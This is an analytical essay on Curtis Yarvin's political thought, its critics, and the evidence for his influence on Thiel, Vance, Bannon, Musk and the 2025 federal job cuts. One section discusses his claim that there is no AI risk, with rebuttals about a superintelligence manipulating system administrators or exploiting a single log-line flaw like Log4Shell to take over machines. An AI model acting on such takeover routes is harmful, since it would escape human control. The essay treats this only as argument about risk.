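David Marchese, the interviewer, warned readers that sympathisers might find Yarvin's historical references helpful, while others would see "gross oversimplification, cherry-picking and personal interpretation presented as fact", a description that fits the Roosevelt claim.

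The political scientist Daniel Drezner attacked other parts of the interview in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?* (Drezner, 2025). He picks out Yarvin's statement that Hitler and Stalin both belonged to a "global democratic revolution" and that Europe had seen nothing like their violence before it. Drezner answers with links to the Spanish Inquisition and a list of massacres in China. A better counterexample is the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908 and ran for profit. Millions of Congolese died, even though Leopold had the secure title that Yarvin thinks makes rulers gentle.

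### Companies as little monarchies

Yarvin also called companies "little monarchies" and told Marchese to look around the room at things they had made, such as an Apple laptop. Drezner replies that this counts only the successes. Most new businesses close within ten years, but a country can't simply shut down and let a competitor take over. The businesses that survive have disasters too, such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands.

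Alexander's deeper objection, in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Moldbug Sold Out*, is that a company can give its chief executive great power because it operates inside a state that enforces the company's rules. If the head of Apple kept all the profits for himself, courts and police would stop him. The head of a state commands the police, so a constitution has to restrain him by other means, and it does so through the separation of powers that Yarvin wants to abolish. Alexander argues that Yarvin used to know this. The board and weapon locks of neocameralism were his attempt to solve the problem, and he now recommends the strong executive without them.

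Alexander listed sixteen conditions from the old blog that Yarvin had called essential, or whose absence he had said would lead to kleptocracy or another Hitler. Alexander concluded that the Trump administration met none of them. They include a board that can dismiss the executive, shareholders who receive the state's revenue as dividends, and a movement that did not begin as a democratic party. The count is a little unfair, since one condition is that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention, which Yarvin can hardly have meant as a safeguard. But by Yarvin's own earlier reasoning, an autocrat without the board and the shareholders is just a gangster who leads a party.

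Alexander allows that Yarvin may not have sold out, since Yarvin once taught that a good reactionary supports whatever government is in power, and even endorsed Joe Biden, half in jest. Alexander thinks despair about the country is the more likely explanation, and he asked Yarvin to point him to any clear account of why he had changed his mind. Yarvin gives part of one in *The frivolity of the pundit right*, where he argues that the American public is too passive to govern itself and can only seize power for a moment and pass it on to the existing oligarchy, a new monarch or a foreign country. That explains why he turned to elections, but not why the man who wins one would be any safer than the populists he had warned against. In the same essay, he accepts that monarchists still have to show how to "get, and keep, a good one".

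### "There is no AI risk"

The comparison with companies also appears in Yarvin's writing on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, from about 2022, he declares that "there is no AI risk" because extra intelligence soon stops being useful, and that the smartest people alive are already near that point. He argues that a superintelligence can influence people only through messages they would take seriously, so a systems administrator's habits limit what it can get him to do. He also argues that it can't work out unobserved facts by thought alone, whether the length of the Emperor of China's nose or a hidden flaw in a distant server. In another article, which *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* summarises, he adds that AI depends on the physical world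 for electricity and that a superintelligence would not understand addition much better than a person does. He advises researchers on AI risk to work for an "accountable monarchy" instead, since governments have the most power to do good and all effective large organisations have one person in charge.

The strongest reply came from a commenter on the essay, who pointed to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in 2021. Yarvin had joked about an AI taking over the world by planting one line in a server's log. Log4Shell meant that one line in a log could give an attacker control of the machine without persuading anybody. The flaw had been there for years in code that anyone could read, so a more capable reader of the code could have found it by thought alone, unlike the emperor's nose. Yarvin's argument also rests on a limit that AI has since passed. He expected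 that "relatively few patterns will be left" for anything smarter than a very smart human, but by late 2026 AI models had found serious flaws in widely used server software and solved famous mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. His point about unobserved facts is still true, though an AI that can run experiments or search the internet can observe them. In a February 2026 interview in London, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), the host raised AI's effect on jobs and governments, and Yarvin argued more generally that present systems were increasingly fragile.

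### Disappointment with Trump

Trump used executive power aggressively in his second term, but Yarvin was dissatisfied almost from the start. Two days after the 2024 election, he told readers that their excitement had peaked. Ava Kofman's New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America* (2025), reports that he dismissed the administration's first months as a "vibes coup". He believed that anything short of a complete takeover would provoke a backlash.

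By October 2025 he was writing that the second Trump revolution "is failing because it deserves to fail". Boing Boing's *Trumpworld court philosopher Curtis Yarvin thinking about how to flee the country* (2025) quotes a post in which he said he had to think about how to flee the country and that others in his position needed "a 2029 plan". Lower immigration and spending cuts did not impress him. Sellers explains in *In a New Post, Curtis Yarvin Thinks Trump Has Failed* that Yarvin does not count a policy as real if a judge or the next election can reverse it.

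Before the midterm elections he predicted that Republicans would be wiped out unless "some kind of very sharp conflict or crisis" revived their energy, according to Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’*. They lost badly in November 2026, but this only weakly supports his theory, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms, including under presidents who attempted no revolution.

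### The essays of 2026

In August 2026 Yarvin published "A real path to grand politics", a long essay that divides politics into two kinds. "Petty" politics consists of obedience, cooperation and regular procedure, and he thinks it eventually locks a country on course for disaster. "Grand" politics is "the politics of the unlimited exception", in which everything can change. His vocabulary resembles that of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception and who later joined the Nazi party. The concept of grand politics also generalizes Yarvin's 2021 plan, since an emergency declared at the inauguration is such an exception.

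*The midterm postmortem* (Yarvin, 2026), published the day after the election, was more practical. Yarvin wrote that the United States had become "a Third World democracy in which parties are armies". He argued that Democrats win because their organisation has "absolute" voting discipline, while every Republican politician raises his own money and follows his own agenda. In his view, a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably bring a permanent one-party state, so Republicans had one election left and had to use it to destroy the Democratic Party as a political force.

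Yarvin wanted Trump to resign at once so that Vice President J.D. Vance could run in 2028 as the incumbent. Under the Twenty-second Amendment, a vice president who serves more than two years of someone else's term can be elected president only once. If Trump had resigned that November, Vance would have lost the chance of a second elected term, which a resignation in late January would have preserved.

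The essay also revises Yarvin's 2021 plan, in which one election would give a president power that no other force could resist. By 2026 he thought that "winning the Presidency is not enough", because Congress is the real chief executive of the government and the president is a rebel in chains. He now saw only two routes to real power: a Congress that passes whatever the White House writes, or a new reading of the constitution that puts the executive beyond the reach of Congress and the courts. Either he had overestimated what a president could do, or Trump had never asked voters for the unlimited mandate that the plan required. The second explanation would protect the theory from almost any failure, since any president who fell short could be said to have asked for too little.

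In *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, the journalist Zack Beauchamp (2026) finds "no actual thought" in either essay and objects that Yarvin makes extraordinary claims without evidence. He writes that every election is a contest for power, so it means nothing to call American elections wars on that ground. Yarvin says that radicals have taken over the Democratic Party, yet House Democrats had just chosen the moderate Hakeem Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. And presidents have been gaining power over the executive branch for decades, as Drezner had also pointed out when Yarvin made the same claim about Congress in 2025.

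Beauchamp is right about the one-party state, the claim on which all of Yarvin's urgency depends. Yarvin supports it only by comparing the country to California, where Democrats dominate by winning real elections. He also undercuts it by remarking that elections have made so little difference that the country has effectively been a one-party state since 1933, which would mean Republicans have little to lose in 2028.

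Yarvin does explain how American parties resemble the armies, though Beauchamp says he never does. He argues that one party has discipline and the other does not, and gives the example of Senate Republicans failing to pass an election bill that would have helped their own side. His claim about discipline is false as he states it, since eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus broke ranks in November 2025 to help Republicans end a government shutdown.

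Beauchamp's broader claim that Yarvin has nothing of value to say also fits the earlier essays less well. *The frivolity of the pundit right* has premises, a chain of reasoning and replies to a named opponent, so a reader can find where the argument fails. *The midterm postmortem* offers far less to argue with, because Yarvin mostly states his conclusions without defending them.

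## His influence on politicians and investors, 2009–2026

Beauchamp thinks Yarvin has nothing to say but still calls him an influence on J.D. Vance, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Most press coverage of Yarvin makes some version of this claim. Some of the evidence for it is on tape or in published emails, but much of it is second-hand or comes from Yarvin himself, who gains from seeming influential.

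### Peter Thiel

Thiel published an essay, *The Education of a Libertarian*, in the journal Cato Unbound in 2009, two years after Yarvin started his blog. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote. Yarvin has since cited the line, but this does not show that Thiel had been reading him. The essay does not mention Yarvin, and Thiel gives reasons of his own. He had spent years on student politics at Stanford with little result, he had just watched the government respond to a debt crisis with more debt, and he thought that women and welfare recipients, whose share of the electorate had grown since 1920, rarely voted for libertarians. After readers protested, he added that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone but had little hope that voting would make things better.

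Thiel and Yarvin also proposed different remedies. Thiel wanted "an escape from politics in all its forms" and looked for it on the internet, in outer space and in floating settlements at sea. Yarvin wanted to replace the government people already lived under. Their ideas are closest in Yarvin's Patchwork, where unhappy residents can leave, but libertarians had been imagining places to escape to for decades.

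By 2014 Thiel knew Yarvin well enough to worry about the association. "How dangerous is it that we are being linked?" he asked Yarvin in a message that The New Yorker published and Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) quotes. It comforted him that "these people" would not believe in a conspiracy "if it hit them over the head". The message shows a friendly relationship that Thiel preferred to keep quiet, but not that Yarvin advised him. Thiel's venture firm had backed Tlon, and Tablet reports that Thiel was in the audience at a live podcast with Yarvin in Los Angeles, at a time when the organiser considered Yarvin "truly radioactive".

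Yarvin himself made the boldest claim about his influence when he told Milo Yiannopoulos, shortly after the 2016 election, that he had been "coaching Thiel". Yiannopoulos was then an editor at the right-wing news site Breitbart. BuzzFeed News obtained their emails and published them the next year; Thiel declined to comment. When Yiannopoulos agreed that Thiel needed guidance on politics, Yarvin replied, "Less than you might think!" He said he had watched the election at Thiel's house and that Thiel was "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully". Yarvin thus partly withdrew his claim in his next message, since someone already enlightened would not need much coaching. He was also writing to someone who wanted to be closer to Thiel.

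In 2023 Thiel told The Atlantic that he found Yarvin an "interesting and powerful" historian but did not think his ideas would "work". He expected that kind of rule to end up looking like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. Thiel had obvious reasons to say this publicly whether or not he believed it, but it is at least his own account of his opinion, unlike the claim about "coaching".

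Some people around Thiel also read Yarvin. Vox reports that about a decade before Vance's rise, a Stanford law student named Blake Masters emailed a link to the blog to a friend who had asked what a book club should read. Masters later wrote a book with Thiel, headed Thiel's foundation and ran unsuccessfully for the Senate in Arizona in 2022 with Thiel's financial backing.

### Steve Bannon and Michael Anton

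In February 2017 Politico reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, read Yarvin's blog, and that Yarvin had "reportedly opened up a line to the White House" through an intermediary. Other newspapers and magazines picked up the story. Yarvin told Vox that he had no contact with Bannon. He joked to The Atlantic that his man in the White House was Bronze Age Pervert, the pseudonymous author of a far-right self-help book.

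The BuzzFeed emails show a more modest connection. In November 2015 Yarvin was advising Yiannopoulos, whom Bannon was promoting at Breitbart, on how to deal with his neo-Nazi followers. Yiannopoulos could have carried messages between Yarvin and Bannon, but that would fall well short of a line of communication to the White House. There is better evidence that Bannon read Yarvin, since the historian Joshua Tait also describes Bannon as an admirer of Yarvin's work.

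Yarvin gave a copy of Bronze Age Pervert's book to Anton, the former Trump official, who reviewed it in 2019 in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal. The review may be the clearest case on record of Yarvin getting a well-placed person to do something.

When the two men recorded their conversation in 2021, Anton challenged Yarvin, saying that the president Yarvin envisioned would "gain power lawfully through an election, and then exercise it unlawfully". In the second Trump administration, Anton became the State Department's director of policy planning, who runs its internal think tank. The government now had a senior official who knew Yarvin's arguments well, but the job concerns foreign policy, and Anton had also served under George W. Bush, before Yarvin's blog existed.

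### Vance and Andreessen

The best evidence that Yarvin influenced a politician comes from Vance. In 2021, as a Senate candidate in Ohio, Vance said on a podcast that if Trump won again, he should fire "every single midlevel bureaucrat", "replace them with our people", and defy the courts if they tried to stop him. In connection with this proposal, Vance volunteered the name of "this guy, Curtis Yarvin, who has written about some of these things".

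On the podcast, Vance credited Yarvin only with having written about some of these things, and he changed Yarvin's proposal. Yarvin wanted to retire everyone as a step towards a different kind of state, whereas Vance wanted to keep the offices and fill them with his own side. Later accounts have read more into the remark than it supports. Duran (2024), in *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas*, argued that Yarvin had inspired both Vance and Thiel, Vance's patron. According to Sellers, Vance has "publicly credited Yarvin with reshaping his worldview".

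In May 2025 an adviser to Vance told CNN that Vance and Yarvin were not close and had met "like once". This is compatible with the podcast, because Vance could have been persuaded by Yarvin's writing without meeting him. The adviser clearly wanted to play down the connection, so the number of meetings may not be exact.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm also invested in Tlon and Urbit, has spoken approvingly of Yarvin and has advised Trump informally. In 2025, Andreessen posted on X that one can read "Yarvin without becoming a monarchist".

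### The gala, the profiles and Musk

In January 2025 Yarvin attended an inaugural gala in Washington, where Politico described him as "an informal guest of honor" and attributed this to his outsize influence on the Trumpian right. Because the gala was hosted by Passage Press, which publishes his books, his status there is weak evidence of what the White House thinks of him.

The New York Times interview appeared the same month. In March, Simon (2025) wrote in Time, in *What We Must Understand About the Dark Enlightenment Movement*, that Yarvin and his movement had won favour with technology executives. CNN followed in May and The New Yorker in June, with *Curtis Yarvin's Plot Against America*, in which Ava Kofman wrote that the administration had "surrealized" his ideas. By September, in *Der neue Reaktionär* (2025), the German public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk was presenting him as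 an influence on Vance. Where these profiles rest on the same podcast remark and the same investments, they add no new evidence of his influence. They did make him much more famous, which is itself a kind of influence.

Mediaite calls Yarvin a close associate of Musk. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that Musk, who had by then left the government and fallen out with Trump, had talked to Yarvin about starting a third party. If so, Musk took Yarvin seriously enough to want his advice, but the talks came too late to explain anything Musk had done in office.

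Yarvin also found an audience abroad. On November 29, 2025, he spoke in São Paulo at the festival of the Free Brazil Movement, which announced a new political party, Mission, at the event. The invitation is evidence of interest in Yarvin, but it is too early to tell whether his ideas will influence what the party does.

### His complaints about the second Trump administration

By the spring of 2025 Yarvin was complaining about the government he was supposed to be guiding. In an essay that Emptywheel (2025) summarises, he divided Trump's officials into "barbarians", who wanted to destroy things, and "mandarins", who wanted to run them. He argued that neither group could decide what needed doing and that without a plan both turned into grifters, the mandarins being "the most convincing grifters of all".

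That October he complained that Trump was putting his effort into "getting rid of one liberal judge" instead of "the whole legal system", according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Actually Failing Fast*. Boing Boing copied a remark about fleeing the country from his post that month on the failing revolution, but the version Carter (2026) quotes in *Curtis Yarvin Was Right About Everything* doesn't include it. Yarvin presumably toned the post down after publication.

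In late December, Yarvin called the Trump administration "a tragedy", according to The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’*. He said it had begun with plenty of "Rubicon energy", named after the river Julius Caesar crossed to seize Rome, but had used it up without defeating the permanent bureaucracy. He warned that Trump and his allies could spend the rest of their lives in prison. After the midterms he was slightly less critical, writing that most of what the administration had done was good, but that the good things were small, such as the new White House ballroom.

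Carter, who loathes Yarvin, thinks these complaints proved correct and that Yarvin saw within weeks that Trump's people lacked the knowledge and the will to end democracy. Carter also credits Yarvin with helping to move authoritarianism from the fringes of the internet to the centre of Republican politics. Both views can be true only if Yarvin changed the party's mood much more than its plans.

### RAGE and the job cuts of 2025

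The mass departure of federal workers in 2025 is the best test of Yarvin's influence, because he had called for retiring all government employees in his 2012 RAGE talk. The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* says the cuts by Musk and his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) came "straight out of Yarvin's playbook".

More than 300,000 people left federal jobs that year, voluntarily or not, according to an Atlantic podcast listing headed *Peter Thiel Is Taking a Break From Democracy*. That was roughly one in eight of the government's about 2.3 million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. About 6 percent, or some 140,000 people, leave in an ordinary year, so the new policy may account for about 160,000 departures, or 7 percent of the workforce. Yarvin's RAGE proposal was to remove every government employee and then install a new form of government.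 The closest match to RAGE was the administration's closure of the foreign aid agency USAID.

A difference in scale does not rule out influence, because politicians often carry out a diluted version of an idea. Proving that Yarvin caused the cuts would take more specific evidence, such as a memo or testimony in which a decision-maker gives his writing as the reason, or a feature of the cuts that appears only in his work. The closest thing to such testimony comes from a DOGE adviser, who told The Washington Post in 2025 that it was an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin. Even if "everyone" is accurate, these people had read plenty of other things, and the adviser did not name a decision that would have gone differently without Yarvin's influence.

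Putting a business executive in charge of the government may be a distinctive feature of Yarvin's thinking. The Bulwark retells a story from early 2021 in which he imagined a people who overthrow their failed government and hand power to the outstanding business leader of the day. The Nerd Reich points out that in 2022 he described a second Trump administration in which a chief executive would run the federal government. Musk's role in early 2025 looked a good deal like this, but he had no formal power to run the executive branch and was gone within months. Presidents had also brought in businessmen to find waste before, as Ronald Reagan did in 1982 with a commission under the industrialist J. Peter Grace. The method of the cuts suggests that Musk drew on his own past. In January 2025 federal employees received an email offering them a paid exit, with the subject line "Fork in the Road",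 which Musk had also used at Twitter in 2022 when he got rid of most of the staff.

Conservatives had other plans, some much older than RAGE. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced its first *Mandate for Leadership* for Reagan in 1981. The 2023 edition, the core of what became known as Project 2025, ran to nearly 900 pages and came with a personnel database and training videos. More than 100 organisations advised on the project. *Implementing Project 2025*, an article in the journal Logos, recounts how Trump carried out many of its proposals in the first ten months of his second term. In October 2020, a year before Vance's podcast, Trump had signed an order, known as Schedule F, that would have made it easy to fire tens of thousands of officials in policy jobs. So even the proposal that Vance connected with Yarvin was close to something Trump had tried.

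The Conversation compares RAGE to Bannon's 2017 vow to deconstruct the administrative state. Bannon could have taken the idea from Yarvin's talk five years earlier, but hostility to the administrative state was standard among conservatives long before Yarvin. Sellers is wrong to list the phrase "administrative state" as part of Yarvin's language, since the political scientist Dwight Waldo used it as a book title in 1948.

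Without Yarvin's writing, Trump would still have had Schedule F, the Heritage plan and Musk, and would very likely have made cuts of about this size. Yarvin does not treat the cuts as his own work either. In November 2026 he called the Project 2025 approach of "tinkering with executive orders" counterproductive, arguing that its successes make the existing system appear to work. He made an exception for closing USAID because it weakened the other side.

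Yarvin may have shaped policy without leaving a record, since influence is seldom documented and readers can forget where they got an idea. But his influence should be easiest to see where he differs from Heritage, and the administration did least there. Yarvin had told Anton that a new Caesar could not let Harvard or The New York Times continue to exist past about the start of April. In April 2025 the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants and contracts to Harvard, then negotiated over terms. Harvard, the Times and the courts all stayed open, and the midterm elections went ahead.

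The Bulwark's view that Yarvin gave people permission fits this record better, though it doesn't fit everyone. Thiel didn't need permission, since he had announced his loss of faith in democracy under his own name in 2009. The view fits Vance best. Republicans had wanted to fire civil servants for decades, but Vance cited Yarvin, a monarchist, while proposing it as a Senate candidate and still won, which showed other politicians that they could do the same.
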